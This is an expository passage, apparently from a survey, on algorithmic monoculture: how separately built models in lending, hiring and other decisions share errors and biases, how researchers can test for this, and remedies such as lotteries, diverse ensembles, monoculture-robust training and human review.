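| Sound applicants refused in G | 0 of 300 | 100 of 300 |
| Sound applicants refused in H | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Defaults among accepted applicants in G | 0 of 300 | 0 of 200 |
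| Defaults among accepted applicants in H | 0 of 300 | 100 of 400 |

In case B, a third of G's sound applicants cannot get a loan anywhere, while every sound applicant from H can. The first two rows are the same in both cases, so measuring agreement more carefully, or choosing a better null model, would not reveal the difference. A researcher also needs to know which group the refused people belong to and whether they would have repaid, and lenders usually don't know about repayment.

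### Splitting agreement into two parts

*Monocultural Biases*, the hiring study by Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, tries to separate shared bias from other agreement without using outcomes. It tests base and post-trained versions of ten open models from ten developers. For each of 76 occupations, the researchers generated ten pairings of a job vacancy with two applicants, using titles, degrees and skills from real online profiles. Each model had to choose one applicant to interview.

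In each pairing, one applicant stayed the same and the other, the candidate, appeared in eight versions that varied by race (Black or White), sex, and age (under 35 or over 45). Names indicated race and sex, and the graduation year indicated age. Each model judged each version 20 times, with the candidate listed first in half of the trials. The callback rate p is the share of trials in which the model chose the candidate.

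For pairing i, version v and model m, the demographic bias is

bᵢᵥₘ = pᵢᵥₘ − pᵢ₀ₘ,

where version 0 is the young White man. If a model chooses the young White man in 12 of 20 trials and the older Black woman in 9, her bias value is 0.45 − 0.60 = −0.15. Bone and colleagues rescale these values within each pairing and correlate them between models. A high bias correlation means that the same demographic changes help or hurt the candidate in both models.

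For the rest of the agreement, they average the eight versions:

p̄ᵢₘ = (pᵢ₀ₘ + pᵢ₁ₘ + … + pᵢ₇ₘ) / 8.

Each candidate's average no longer depends on which version the model saw. The correlation between two models' averages is the residual correlation, which is high when both models tend to prefer the same candidates regardless of race, sex or age.

Post-training raised the residual correlation by 0.377 on average and the bias correlation by 0.092. Bone and colleagues counted a candidate as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose them less than half the time. The base models excluded 5.6% of candidates by this measure, and the post-trained models excluded 17.3%. Across the eight demographic groups, the rates ranged from 2.9% to 8.3% before post-training and from 12.2% to 21.7% after it. Age made the most difference, with post-trained models excluding 20.1% of the older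 versions and 14.5% of the younger ones.

### Evidence for both readings

Some of these results fit justified agreement. To measure how well an applicant suits a job, the researchers compared the applicant's title, degree and skills with the vacancy, using a small language model that scores how similar two texts are in meaning. Post-training increased the weight on matching skills in all ten models. In IBM's Granite 4, that weight was close to zero in the base version and large in the post-trained version. Exclusion also rose for every group. Even the least excluded group had a rate of 12.2% after post-training, more than twice the overall rate for the base models.

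The age results fit shared bias. All ten post-trained models were less likely to choose the older versions of candidates, by between 1.2 and 12.7 percentage points. The older and younger versions differed only in graduation year and name, so qualifications cannot explain the 5.6-point gap in exclusion. A candidate counted as excluded only if at least nine models turned them down, so the disadvantage fell on the same people.

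But age accounts for only a small part of the overall exclusion rate, which would have fallen from 17.3% to 14.5% if the older versions had been excluded as rarely as the younger ones. Whether post-training made exclusion more unequal depends on the measure. The difference between the most and least excluded groups grew from 5.4 to 9.5 points, while the ratio between them fell from 2.9 to 1.8.

The level of exclusion is a poor guide to what would happen in a real job search, because every model compares the candidate with the same rival. If ten models chose independently and at random, about 1% of candidates would lose in at least nine of them. If the models always agreed, about half would, since one person in each pair has to lose. Greater agreement therefore produces more exclusion in this design even if every choice is right. When the researchers instead asked the models to rate one applicant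 from 1 to 10, post-trained models excluded between 47% and 55% of each group. Older applicants still did worse, but the overall level of exclusion was very different from the level in the paired comparisons.

### Does the residual correlation reflect merit?

Bone and colleagues suggest that the residual correlation rose because post-trained models are better at picking the best applicant. The match measures explain 16.5% of the variation in callback rates for post-trained models, up from 9.3% for base models, while the candidate's demographics explain about 1.6%. These figures support the explanation less than they seem to, because two models that shared only what the match measures capture could have callback rates that correlate at most at about 0.165. The maximum is somewhat higher for rates averaged over eight versions, but much of the 0.377 rise in the residual correlation must still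 come from something else.

Some of the models' agreement could reflect merit that the measures don't capture. For example, a recruiter might reasonably prefer a chief engineer to a senior project engineer, though both titles resemble the one in the vacancy. The agreement could also reflect a shared preference for well-known universities, since the profiles name the applicant's school and the measures don't include it. The study has no data on how well anyone did the job. Its measure of merit also comes from a language model, so the ten models may agree with it partly because they learned similar associations between words.

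Some demographic bias also remains in the residual correlation, because the rival's name and graduation year stay the same in all eight versions and averaging doesn't remove their influence. If every model marks down people with early graduation years, every model will favor the candidate when the rival is 57, and this will count as agreement unrelated to bias. The effect is probably small, because the candidate's own demographics explain so little of the variation and the rival's should matter about as much.

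A larger problem with comparing the two correlations is that the bias correlation uses rates from 20 trials each, while the residual correlation uses averages over 160. When a model is evenly split between two applicants, a rate from 20 trials has a standard error of 0.11, about twice the average age penalty in the post-trained models. If two models had an identical age penalty of six points and were otherwise evenly split, the penalty would contribute a variance of 0.0009 across the eight versions and chance would contribute 0.0125, so their bias correlation would be only 0.07. A rise of 0.092 is therefore compatible with a bias that the models largely share, and the two figures don't show that bias accounts for about a fifth of the new agreement.

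When models agree for good reasons, a small shared bias can also do more harm. Suppose all ten models would choose a young candidate 53% of the time. A six-point penalty for age lowers the rate to 47% in every model, so all ten exclude an older version of the same candidate. If the models disagreed about which candidates were borderline, the same penalty would change the result in only one or two of them, and the candidate would still have a chance with the other eight or nine.

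### Comparing training stages

If separately built models acquire the same bias at the same stage of training, a shared practice is a plausible cause. In *Monocultural Biases*, the age penalty grew by a median of 4.7 points in eight of the ten models and shrank slightly in the other two, Falcon H1 and Qwen 3.5.

An average over ten models can suggest a common cause even when only two of them changed much, as the results on race show. Post-training shifted decisions towards Black candidates by 1.5 points on average, but without Gemma 3 and Granite 4 the shift was practically zero. The base versions of those two models had favoured White candidates by about seven points, and their post-trained versions were close to neutral.

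The Allen Institute for AI releases copies of its Olmo model from several points in post-training, which allowed a comparison between stages. The penalty for older candidates rose from 5.1 points in the base model to 10.1 points after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and hardly changed in the two later stages. Supervised fine-tuning also produced the largest increase in how much the match measures explained, four percentage points. The next stage, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, added another 1.6 points, while demographics came to explain 0.9 points less. Better selection therefore need not come with more bias, though this evidence is from one model.

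Knowing when in training a bias appeared doesn't show whether it is unjustified, because a developer could introduce both a legitimate criterion and an illegitimate one with the same set of examples. Comparisons with base models are also difficult to interpret, because these models are not trained to answer questions and may seem neutral partly because they choose almost at random.

### Changing one attribute in several models

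An audit that changes one irrelevant detail can test for shared bias if the researcher also checks whether the change affects different models' decisions in the same cases. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) applies this test outside lending and hiring. Eight models each recommended one paper from a list of ten, and the researchers then changed the papers' marks of authority.

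Any two models recommended the same paper 43.9% of the time on average, compared with 10% if they had picked at random. They agreed much less on which recommendations changed, with an average κ of 0.143 in one condition and 0.062 in another that inflated the authority of certain papers. If each model changed its recommendation on 40% of the queries, a κ of 0.143 would mean that two models both changed or both kept their recommendations on 59% of them, compared with 52% by chance.

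Each model could thus be swayed by authority, but mostly on different queries, so a shared bias toward authority probably explains little of their agreement. They may instead have agreed because they recognised the most relevant paper, or because they shared another preference that the test did not cover.

The same limit applies to case B of the loan example. Changing the group on the form would expose the bias if the models respond to the group itself, but not if they respond to a proxy such as postcode.

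Researchers also have to decide whether the detail is irrelevant. In the hiring study, a model might treat an early graduation year next to a junior job title as a sign of a slow career. The experiment shows that the year affects the decision, but the judgment that it shouldn't comes from ethics or employment law.

### Comparing the models with what happened

Agreement between models is justified if their shared predictions about people turn out to be right. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) tested this with judgments of teachers. They gave 16 language models transcripts of mathematics lessons for children aged about nine to eleven in four US school districts, and asked the models to rate seven aspects of the teaching. Trained experts had already rated the same lessons from video. The data also include value-added scores, which estimate how much more a teacher's pupils learned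 in a year than their earlier results and circumstances would predict.

Hardy and Kim compared two sets of scores by checking, for every pair of lessons, whether both sets ranked the two lessons in the same order. Their measure, Kendall's τ, is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, with an adjustment for ties. If 60% of pairs are in the same order and 40% are in the opposite order, τ is 0.2.

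The models' ratings resembled each other more than the experts' ratings. Models that agreed more with the experts did not match pupils' learning correspondingly better, and on some aspects of teaching their ratings ran in the opposite direction to pupils' learning. Hardy and Kim then kept only the cases where three models agreed. If agreement were a sign of accuracy, this should have improved the match with pupils' learning, but it often made the match worse, especially for ratings of how teachers managed behaviour and dealt with pupils' mistakes.

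The result is a clear reason not to treat a unanimous verdict as correct, but value-added scores are a rough standard. They cover a teacher's whole year, while the models saw part of one lesson. Random error from this mismatch would pull τ towards zero, so it would not by itself explain a consistently negative relationship.

Hardy and Kim's evidence that the models share their errors is more mixed. Only about 4% of the variation in error size came from combinations of lesson and question that affected all models alike, while 19% came from combinations whose effect differed by model. The shared part was much larger when they accounted for the direction of the errors. The models therefore seem to have erred in the same direction on many lessons, but by different amounts.

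A comparison with outcomes doesn't need to involve groups, so it can expose a shared mistake that nobody thought to look for, such as rating fluent classroom talk too highly. But finding that models are often wrong when they agree doesn't show that they are wrong more often about one group.

### Wrongful refusals by group

A researcher can take the people whom every model refused, identify those who would have repaid, and compare the groups. In case B, the shared refusals include a third of the applicants from G who would have repaid and none of those from H. In case A, they include none from either group.

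Which group the models appear to treat worse can depend on the denominator of the error rate. Suppose group G has 400 applicants who would repay a loan and 100 who would default, while group H has 100 who would repay and 400 who would default. All the models refuse everyone who would default, along with the same 40 applicants from G and 20 from H who would repay. Mistakes make up 29% of refusals in G (40 of 140) and 5% in H (20 of 420), so the models appear to treat G worse. But they refuse 10% of the applicants who would repay in G and 20% in H, which suggests they treat H worse. The second comparison is the relevant one for an applicant who would repay.

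Even a correct comparison does not prove bias, because the facts may predict outcomes less well for one group. One way to investigate this is to check whether people found the same cases hard. Toups and colleagues did this with photographs of skin lesions that had been diagnosed by biopsy. The two models failed together no more often than chance would predict on images that both dermatologists classified correctly, but their failures overlapped on images that both dermatologists got wrong.

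Difficulty therefore seems to explain much of the overlap in that study, but it explains the pattern by skin tone less well, since only the models' errors showed that pattern. A lender could run a similar check by giving loan officers the files of applicants every model rejected, though the officers may share the models' biases.

### Outcomes that exist only for accepted people

The last two tests require data on what refused applicants would have done if approved, which credit files do not record. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for judging a new system come from decisions made by the system it is meant to improve.

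The five lenders in case B have repayment records for the 600 people they accepted. All 200 from G repaid, as did 300 of the 400 from H. If an auditor uses these records to test a sixth model that makes the same decisions as the other five, the model approves all 600, so it is right about 100% of the people from G and 75% of those from H. It also approves every sound applicant in the file, so it satisfies equality of opportunity. The model appears to work better for G because the 100 people it wrongly rejects are missing from the test.

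*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research in which testing lending algorithms on approved applicants gave a misleading picture of their accuracy and fairness for all applicants. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) states more generally that, without further assumptions, data with outcomes only for selected people do not determine a model's average error or any disparity that depends on the true outcome.

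The range of possibilities can be wide. In case B, the 300 refused applicants from G might all have defaulted or all have repaid, so the lenders could have refused anywhere from 0% to 60% (300 of 500) of G's sound applicants. For H, the range is 0% to 25% (100 of 400). The true figures are 33% and 0%, but the lenders' files are also consistent with no wrongful refusals in either group.

A common response is to fill in the missing outcomes with a model trained on accepted applicants. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models* uses versions of this method, and *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) considers it. Its accuracy depends on whether refused applicants resemble accepted ones with the same recorded features. In case B, a crude version that used only group membership would predict that all refused applicants from G and 75% of those from H would have repaid. It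 would put wrongful refusals at 60% in G and 20% in H. In case A, it would put them at 40% in both groups, although the lenders refused no sound applicants. More features would improve the estimates only if the lenders had accepted some people like those they refused.

Agreement between lenders makes this condition harder to meet. If lenders accept 10% of the applicants of some type, a statistician can count each accepted person ten times to represent the whole type. If every lender refuses everyone of that type, the statistician has no accepted applicants to count. When lenders disagree, some of the people one lender refuses get loans from another, and their repayment records show whether the first lender was right. If five models agree completely, there is no such evidence about the people they refuse.

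De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, propose using agreement among experts to capture what recorded outcomes miss. They studied a child abuse hotline, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. Existing models predict whether a child will be removed from home, but a child may be at risk even if removal is unnecessary. De-Arteaga and colleagues identified cases on which the workers would consistently make the same decision, and trained a model to treat that decision as the correct answer. For the other cases, they used the recorded outcome. The resulting model was better at identifying certain high-risk children whom the recorded outcome missed.

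This is good evidence that agreement can reflect knowledge missing from the outcome data. But the method assumes that consistent experts are right. De-Arteaga and colleagues say that the experts may instead share a mistaken belief or a bias, and that the observed data alone cannot rule this out. They recommend comparing decision rates between groups for warning signs, though a difference would not prove bias. In case B, their method would label the refusals of all 100 sound applicants from G as correct, and the next model would be trained to refuse them too.

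Decision rates can be compared without knowing outcomes. In case B, the lenders refuse 60% of G and 20% of H, compared with 40% of each in case A. This difference points to bias only because the example says that both groups repay equally often, which a real lender would not know about its applicants.

### Comparing accepted borrowers

Another test, called an outcome test, compares how often accepted borrowers from each group repay, so it uses only repayments that lenders observe. If one group's borrowers repay more often, the lender may have held them to a stricter standard. The test separates the two cases above because all accepted borrowers repay in case A, while in case B the rates are 100% for G and 75% for H.

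The test can also find bias where there is none. Suppose lenders accept anyone with a default risk below 20%. Most accepted borrowers in G have a risk of about 5%, and most in H about 15%. G's borrowers will repay about 95% of their loans and H's about 85%, although the lenders applied the same standard to both. This happens because the test uses the average repayment rate, while a stricter standard affects the borrower who only just qualifies. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) gives a similar lending example.

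The opposite mistake is possible too. Suppose the lenders accept people from G only if their risk of default is below 10%, but accept people from H if it is below 20%. If most accepted borrowers in G have a risk of 9% and most in H have a risk of 5%, G's borrowers will default more often, and the test will wrongly suggest that the lenders favoured G.

Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, developed an alternative that estimates each group's threshold and risk distribution together. They applied it to 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that the simple outcome test could mislead in practice. Their method would be more informative about lenders, but it requires assumptions about the shape of the risk distribution, including the risk of applicants the lenders refused.

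### Biased labels

Complete outcomes would not solve the problem if the records were biased. Suppose researchers have a label for all 1,000 applicants, but the labels wrongly list as defaulters the 100 sound applicants from G whom the models in case B refuse. G then has 300 recorded defaulters and H has 200. According to these records, the models in case A approve 100 defaulters from G, and the models in case B approve 100 from H. Both sets of models appear 90% accurate, although their true accuracies are 100% in case A and 80% in case B. The records also show no wrongful refusals in case B, so the error rates by group would not reveal that the models refused sound applicants from G.

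More information can make a model worse when the label it predicts is biased. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, explain this with arrests, which courts use as a proxy for crimes. Suppose one person is likely to commit five offences in a heavily policed area, with a 50% chance of arrest for each. Another is likely to commit eight in a lightly policed area, with a 25% chance of arrest for each. The first person can expect 2.5 arrests and the second can expect 2. A model given the neighbourhood will predict arrests better by scoring the first person higher, even though the second is likely to commit more crimes.

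Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general version of the result. In a model where a feature has a simple linear effect, leaving it out improves predictions of the true outcome if, among people who are otherwise alike, the feature is related to the recorded and true outcomes in opposite directions. Several models could therefore all use the neighbourhood, agree more closely, and predict recorded arrests better while becoming worse at predicting crime.

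Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had to simulate crimes in their study of 25,918 felony cases because nobody has complete records of them. Health care offers a firmer test because some data include both the label and a better measure of need. A well-known US algorithm chose patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs, but the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Using data based on this case, the researchers trained two models to predict costs, one with 150 features and one with 128 that left out past spending and demographics. They then checked how many of the selected patients had at least three chronic diseases the next year. The smaller model found more of these patients at every programme size, and it selected more Black patients.

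Ordinary checks would have missed the fault. According to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, models predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional evaluation would have approved the algorithm because cost reliably measures how much care people use. Separately built models could all have predicted these patients' costs accurately, agreed with one another, and still disadvantaged the same sick people.

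Models trained on biased records learn the bias quickly. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* changed some of a disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative before training, and the models then recognised far fewer of that group's true positives. This did more damage than having too few members of the group in the data. Even when the label bias was weak, leaving the group out of the training data altogether gave better results. A language model that answers without examples does not learn from a lender's records in this way, but a lender who uses those records to choose a model or set a threshold will tend to prefer one that reproduces the errors in the records.

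Researchers cannot detect label bias from the records alone, because a real difference between groups and a biased measurement can produce identical data. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* recommends consulting experts, running dedicated experiments or, under certain assumptions, comparing the label with other outcomes. For example, a lender could check whether people recorded as defaulters had stopped paying or had been charged a disputed fee. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), researchers automated the labelling of what people did after release from prison, which gave them far more outcomes than manual labelling had. Models built with the new labels predicted better and had smaller gaps in error rates between groups.

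## Remedies and what each one costs

A remedy for wrongful refusals helps only if it addresses their cause. Suppose five lenders all refuse an applicant who would have repaid. If each lender's score was noisy, averaging several scores might have helped. If all the models give too much weight to the same misleading feature, averaging repeats the mistake, and the lenders need a model without that bias. If the training data included nobody like the applicant, they need more data about such people. If the available facts could not settle the case, a better model would hardly have helped, and the lenders can only choose how to spread the effects of chance among applicants.

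### Buying from another vendor

Using different models may only partly remedy monoculture, because Kim and colleagues found that accurate models share many errors even when they come from different companies. A later fact-checking experiment had a similar result. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tested whether an auditor from Google's Gemma family would share fewer errors with a judge from Alibaba's Qwen family, but the Gemma model's errors resembled those of the larger Qwen judge more than the smaller Qwen model's did.

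Replacing a judge helped more when the two models made different errors. Replacing the larger Qwen judge gained 10.0 points where the replacement's errors were least like the judge's (an error consistency of 0.34) and 3.0 points where they were most alike (0.65). The comparison covers six set-ups and two judges, so it is only suggestive, but it gives a lender reason to measure how often two models fail on the same past applicants before paying for both.

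Choosing models by measured diversity seems to help a little. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared majority votes by diverse groups of models with votes by equally capable groups. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, by between 0.2 and 4.3 per 100 questions. The largest reduction was on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, but the diverse groups also gave 1.2 fewer correct answers per 100 there and left 5.5 more questions unanswered. Unanswered cases are a problem for a lender, who still has to decide about the applicant when the models cannot agree.

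### Averaging several scores

A lender can also average the risk scores of several models. Suppose each of n models makes errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² / n.

Each model's error behaves like the sum of a shared part and an individual part. The shared part is the same in every model for a given applicant and has variance ρσ². The individual part has variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging n models divides the variance of the individual part by n but does not reduce the shared part. If σ is 0.10 and ρ is 0.5, averaging five models reduces the standard deviation of the error from 0.10 to 0.077, and adding more models cannot bring it below 0.071. Averaging five models with independent errors would reduce it to 0.045.

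*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) finds a similar floor when language models answer questions together. It also proves that a buyer should choose the most accurate models if their errors are independent. When the errors are correlated, a more varied group can do better even if its average accuracy is lower.

A bias that is the same for every applicant does not appear in the variance. If every model scores older people 0.05 too high, so does the average. Averaging can make such a bias more harmful. In the earlier example of five noisy lenders with a shared bias, the sound applicant had a 91% chance of at least one approval. If the lenders all used the average of their scores, that chance would fall to 25%.

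### Letting models discuss a case

Some systems have models discuss a case until they agree. In *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) tested such panels on two standard datasets, Adult (income) and German Credit. In each panel, three different models discussed each person for up to five rounds. The models read and refined each other's answers from the start in one format, and each wrote a draft alone first in the other.

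The members' biases did not predict the panel's. In one panel, the gap in accuracy between men and women was 0.108 to 0.115 for each member but rose to 0.133 or 0.136 for the panel, depending on the format. In another, the members' gaps were 0.095 to 0.109, and the panel's fell to 0.092 or 0.077. Compared with a single member, the median panel reduced the gap by 3% on Adult and 8% on German Credit. In the worst 5% of comparisons, the gap grew by at least 38% on Adult and 45% on German Credit.

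Some of these changes are probably due to chance. The Adult test used only 488 people, so the accuracy gap has a standard error of roughly 0.035. Comparing panels and members on the same people makes the estimated changes somewhat more precise. An accuracy gap also doesn't show which sex the errors hurt. Still, Madigan and colleagues have good reason to conclude that a lender must test the panel itself, not just its members.

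### Lotteries among close cases

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, draw on the philosopher John Broome's account of fairness to argue that decision makers should often choose by lottery. If a hospital has one kidney and two patients with equal claims to it, giving it to one of them outright overrides the other's claim. A lottery gives both a chance, which Broome considers the next best thing to receiving the kidney. He adds that if equal claims require equal chances, a slightly weaker claim should not mean no chance. The lottery should therefore give people with stronger claims better odds. If the claims depend on survival probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, the patients would have a 51% and a 49% chance of receiving the kidney.

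Using predictions gives two further reasons for lotteries. Risk scores are uncertain, so ranking people strictly by score puts too much weight on small differences. And if many decision makers follow similar rankings, the same people are rejected repeatedly, while separate lotteries would give some of them a place.

The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that a weighted lottery can itself be very unfair. In Jain and colleagues' version of the objection, one patient has a 99% chance of survival and the other has a 1% chance, and the patient with the 1% chance wins the lottery. Their answer is a partial lottery. For example, an agency with 250 training places for 1,000 unemployed people could give 125 places to the highest scorers and fill the other 125 by a lottery among the next 250 people, with their chances weighted by score.

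Jain and colleagues tried the partial lottery on Swiss unemployment records, aiming to select people who would otherwise stay unemployed for at least a year. When they selected the top quarter by score, about 63% of the selections were correct, and the partial lottery lowered this rate by only 0.8%. In another version, they trained 11 models on random halves of the data and gave places to everyone whom all 11 selected. They distributed the remaining places by lottery, weighted by how many models selected each person. With random forests, this version distributed 32% of places by lottery and lowered the success rate only from 64.3% to 64.1%.

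In a simulation where claims followed a bell curve, a partial lottery reduced the expected benefit by about 2%. With three or more decision makers, it also cut the rate of systemic exclusion by more than 20%. One person could win several places in the simulation, but people can usually take only one job, so lotteries would probably reduce exclusion less in hiring. Lotteries also do little for people whose scores fall far below the cut-off because of a shared bias. In the example above, 625 of the 1,000 people have no chance at any agency that uses the same scores and rules.

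Lotteries are usually criticized as arbitrary, since the difference between winner and loser has nothing to do with either person. *Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022) draws a distinction that answers part of this criticism. It calls a choice arbitrary if nobody considered it, perhaps because nobody noticed there was a choice, and random if someone deliberately left it to chance. By this definition, a refusal that depends on the order of the columns in a prompt is arbitrary, while a lottery that an agency adopts for a stated reason is not. The loser still has no reason for losing, but if the scores cannot reliably separate two people, a strict ranking would not provide a good reason either.

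Jain and colleagues do not think ordinary human inconsistency can replace a lottery, because it doesn't follow the strength of people's claims and prejudice can concentrate bad outcomes on the same groups. They also exclude criminal trials, since a defendant's guilt does not depend on a comparison with other defendants.

Broome's argument is about scarce goods, so it applies less well to a lender that approves everyone below a certain risk. Such a lender has another reason to randomize, because it learns who repays only from the people it accepts. Suppose it earns $1,000 on a repaid loan and loses $9,000 on a default. Making 100 loans at random to people with an estimated 12% risk of default would cost about $20,000 on average if the estimate is right, but the lender would find out whether the model had overestimated their risk. Random lending is one of the few ways to discover a bias that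 all lenders share.

### Choosing a less discriminatory model

A lender can also look for a model that is just as accurate but refuses fewer members of a disadvantaged group. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) found that retraining often produces such models. The gap between the highest and lowest disparate impact was frequently about 20%, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. The main exception was random forests trained on US mortgage data, where choosing the model with the least disparate impact could reduce accuracy by about 5%. The paper used small public datasets. According to the paper, models in industry would probably vary less because companies train on more data.

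Black, Koepke and colleagues argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that lenders, employers and landlords should have a legal duty to make a reasonable search for equally accurate models that discriminate less. A company can hardly call a discriminatory model necessary, they argue, if it could have found such an alternative. Someone who would have got a loan under the original model may object to being refused under its replacement. The legal scholar Pauline Kim, whose argument Black and colleagues discuss in *Model Multiplicity*, replies that nobody is entitled to have a lender choose one equally accurate model over another.

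*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) concludes that finding the ideal model may be infeasible, though efficient methods can find better ones. A model that reduces disparities in the test data may not reduce them among new applicants.

In *Allocation Multiplicity*, Jain and colleagues measured how much a search for a less discriminatory model can miss, using data modelled on the hospital programme whose algorithm predicted costs instead of need. In one simulation, the hospital had places for 250 of 1,000 patients, and about a third qualified because they would have at least two chronic illnesses the next year. Four methods each produced roughly 1,000 or more models of similar quality. Even in the least discriminatory selection from these models, the chosen Black patients had about 1.12 times as many chronic illnesses as the chosen White patients, which suggests that Black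 patients had to be sicker to get a place. A selection with the same number of qualified patients could have had a ratio of 0.86. Depending on the method, 15% to 30% of qualified patients did not get a place under any of the models.

The comparison is demanding because finding the better selection requires knowing who will be ill next year, so a hospital could not have found it by searching longer among the same models. Jain and colleagues recommend collecting more informative data, looking for more varied models, and using lotteries.

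A lender searching for a less discriminatory model also ignores what other lenders do. Gradwohl and colleagues found in experiments on loan records that making each model fairer on its own can widen the gap across two lenders. If every lender adopts the same less discriminatory model, they will all refuse the same people.

### Training models not to fail together

A company that supplies several lenders could instead build models that are rarely all wrong about the same person. *Monoculture Robust Learning*, a November 2026 paper by Lee Cohen, Jon Kleinberg and Omer Reingold, treats this as a mathematical problem. A learning method receives one set of correctly labelled examples and must produce k accurate models, one for each lender, with only a small chance that all k are wrong about the same person.

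A supplier with enough data can divide it into k samples and train a model on each, one for each of k lenders. If a model trained on one sample is wrong about a certain person with probability q, all k models are wrong about that person with probability qᵏ. For five lenders and a q of 0.1, that probability is one in 100,000.

The algorithm that Cohen and colleagues analyse gives every model the same data. It runs a randomized learning method k times, with a new random seed (the starting point for the method's random choices) each time. The method must be pointwise replicable. This means that if it keeps the same seed but trains on two different samples, its predictions for any given person differ with probability at most r. If q is below 0.5, then for at least a share 1 − √r of possible training samples,

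chance that all k models are wrong ≤ (2q + √r)ᵏ.

To prove this, Cohen and colleagues define a seed's usual prediction for a person as the one it gives on most samples. If that prediction is wrong, the seed errs on at least half of all samples. The average error is at most q, so at most a share 2q of seeds can have a wrong usual prediction. On all but a share √r of samples, at most a share √r of seeds depart from their usual prediction. On those samples, a new seed is therefore wrong with probability at most 2q + √r, and k independent seeds are all wrong with probability at most (2q + √r)^k.

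For five lenders, a q of 0.1 and an r of 0.0001, the bound is about one in 2,400 for at least 99% of training samples. With an r of 0.01, the guarantee could fail for up to 10% of samples. That is no better than giving every lender the same model, which would be wrong about this person 10% of the time. But a small r requires a lot of data, because the amount needed grows roughly with 1/r². Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend dividing the data unless the supplier needs replicability for another reason. If the total amount of data is fixed, though, dividing it leaves each model with fewer examples to learn from, which usually makes it less accurate.

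No training method can supply information that is missing from the data. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group that repays reliably but looks risky. A training sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including nobody from that group. If it includes nobody, all the models trained on it may refuse the group's members, even if the models use different random seeds. A sample of 5,000 people reduces the chance of missing the group to 0.7%.

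A shared base model causes a similar problem. Suppose half of the available base models lead a lender to wrongly refuse a certain applicant 90% of the time, and the other half do so 10% of the time. If five lenders each pick a base model independently, the chance that all five refuse the applicant is 3%. If they share one, the chance is 30%, and repeating only the later training does not lower it. The theory also assumes correct labels. If the records wrongly list sound borrowers as defaulters, refusing them will count as a success.

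### Sending unstable cases to a person

Lenders can also let a person decide the cases on which models are unreliable. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, calculate a consistency score for each case from several models of similar accuracy:

consistency = |average score − 0.5| − average change in score after a small change to the input.

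The small changes are random shifts in the numbers that represent the case inside the model. The formula assumes a decision threshold of 0.5. If five models give an applicant an average score of 0.70 and the shifts move each score by 0.05 on average, the consistency is (0.70 − 0.50) − 0.05 = 0.15. For an applicant with an average score of 0.60 and the same average shift, it is 0.05. A lender that required a consistency of at least 0.10 would automate the first decision and send the second to a loan officer. A lender with a different decision threshold, such as 0.10, would have to adapt the formula.

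Banerjee and colleagues tested the method on tasks that included tabular data, using language models with further training. Using several models instead of checking a single one substantially reduced the number of wrong predictions that nobody reviewed, but moderately increased the number of reviews. The tests assume that the reviewer is always right. Review also takes time. If a lender sends 20% of 10,000 applications to staff who spend 15 minutes on each, the reviews take 500 hours.

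This remedy helps with borderline cases but doesn't catch a bias the models share. As Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge, models can agree and all be wrong. If five models confidently refuse a group of sound applicants, each refusal gets a high consistency score and no loan officer sees it. A lender could partly fix this by also sending a random sample of confident refusals for review.

### Opening other routes

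In *Algorithmic Pluralism*, Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2024) propose changing the structure of opportunities as well as the models. They build on the work of Joseph Fishkin, who discusses an imaginary society that gives wealth and esteem only to warriors, chosen by a contest at age 16. Even if the contest were accurate and all children had the same training, people with other talents would have no way to succeed. Fishkin calls such a decision point a bottleneck. Its severity depends on how many people and opportunities it affects and how strictly it bars those who fail. Its legitimacy is separate and depends on how well its purpose justifies it. Jain and colleagues argue that reducing severe bottlenecks is urgent, and that even a legitimate one can violate equal opportunity.

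Lenders could use different evidence instead of different models of the same credit file. One might consider rent payments, while another might offer a small first loan and increase it after repayment. New evidence can correct an error that every model of the credit file shares, which averaging the models' results cannot do. But lenders have to pay to collect and check the evidence, and applicants have to meet several sets of requirements.

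The benefit to applicants is also uncertain. Hedden and Raghavan consider the objection that a single algorithm makes it harder for people to work towards a better result and too easy for them to game the system without becoming better candidates. They conclude that these considerations favour variety in some respects and uniformity in others.

### What the law examines

Testing one company at a time can miss a disparity that builds up across many. Suppose five employers each select 50% of White applicants and 42.5% of Black applicants. The ratio of these rates is 0.85, so each employer passes the four-fifths rule. If their decisions are independent within each group, all five reject 3.1% of the White applicants who apply everywhere and 6.3% of the Black applicants who do, so Black applicants are about twice as likely to be rejected by every employer.

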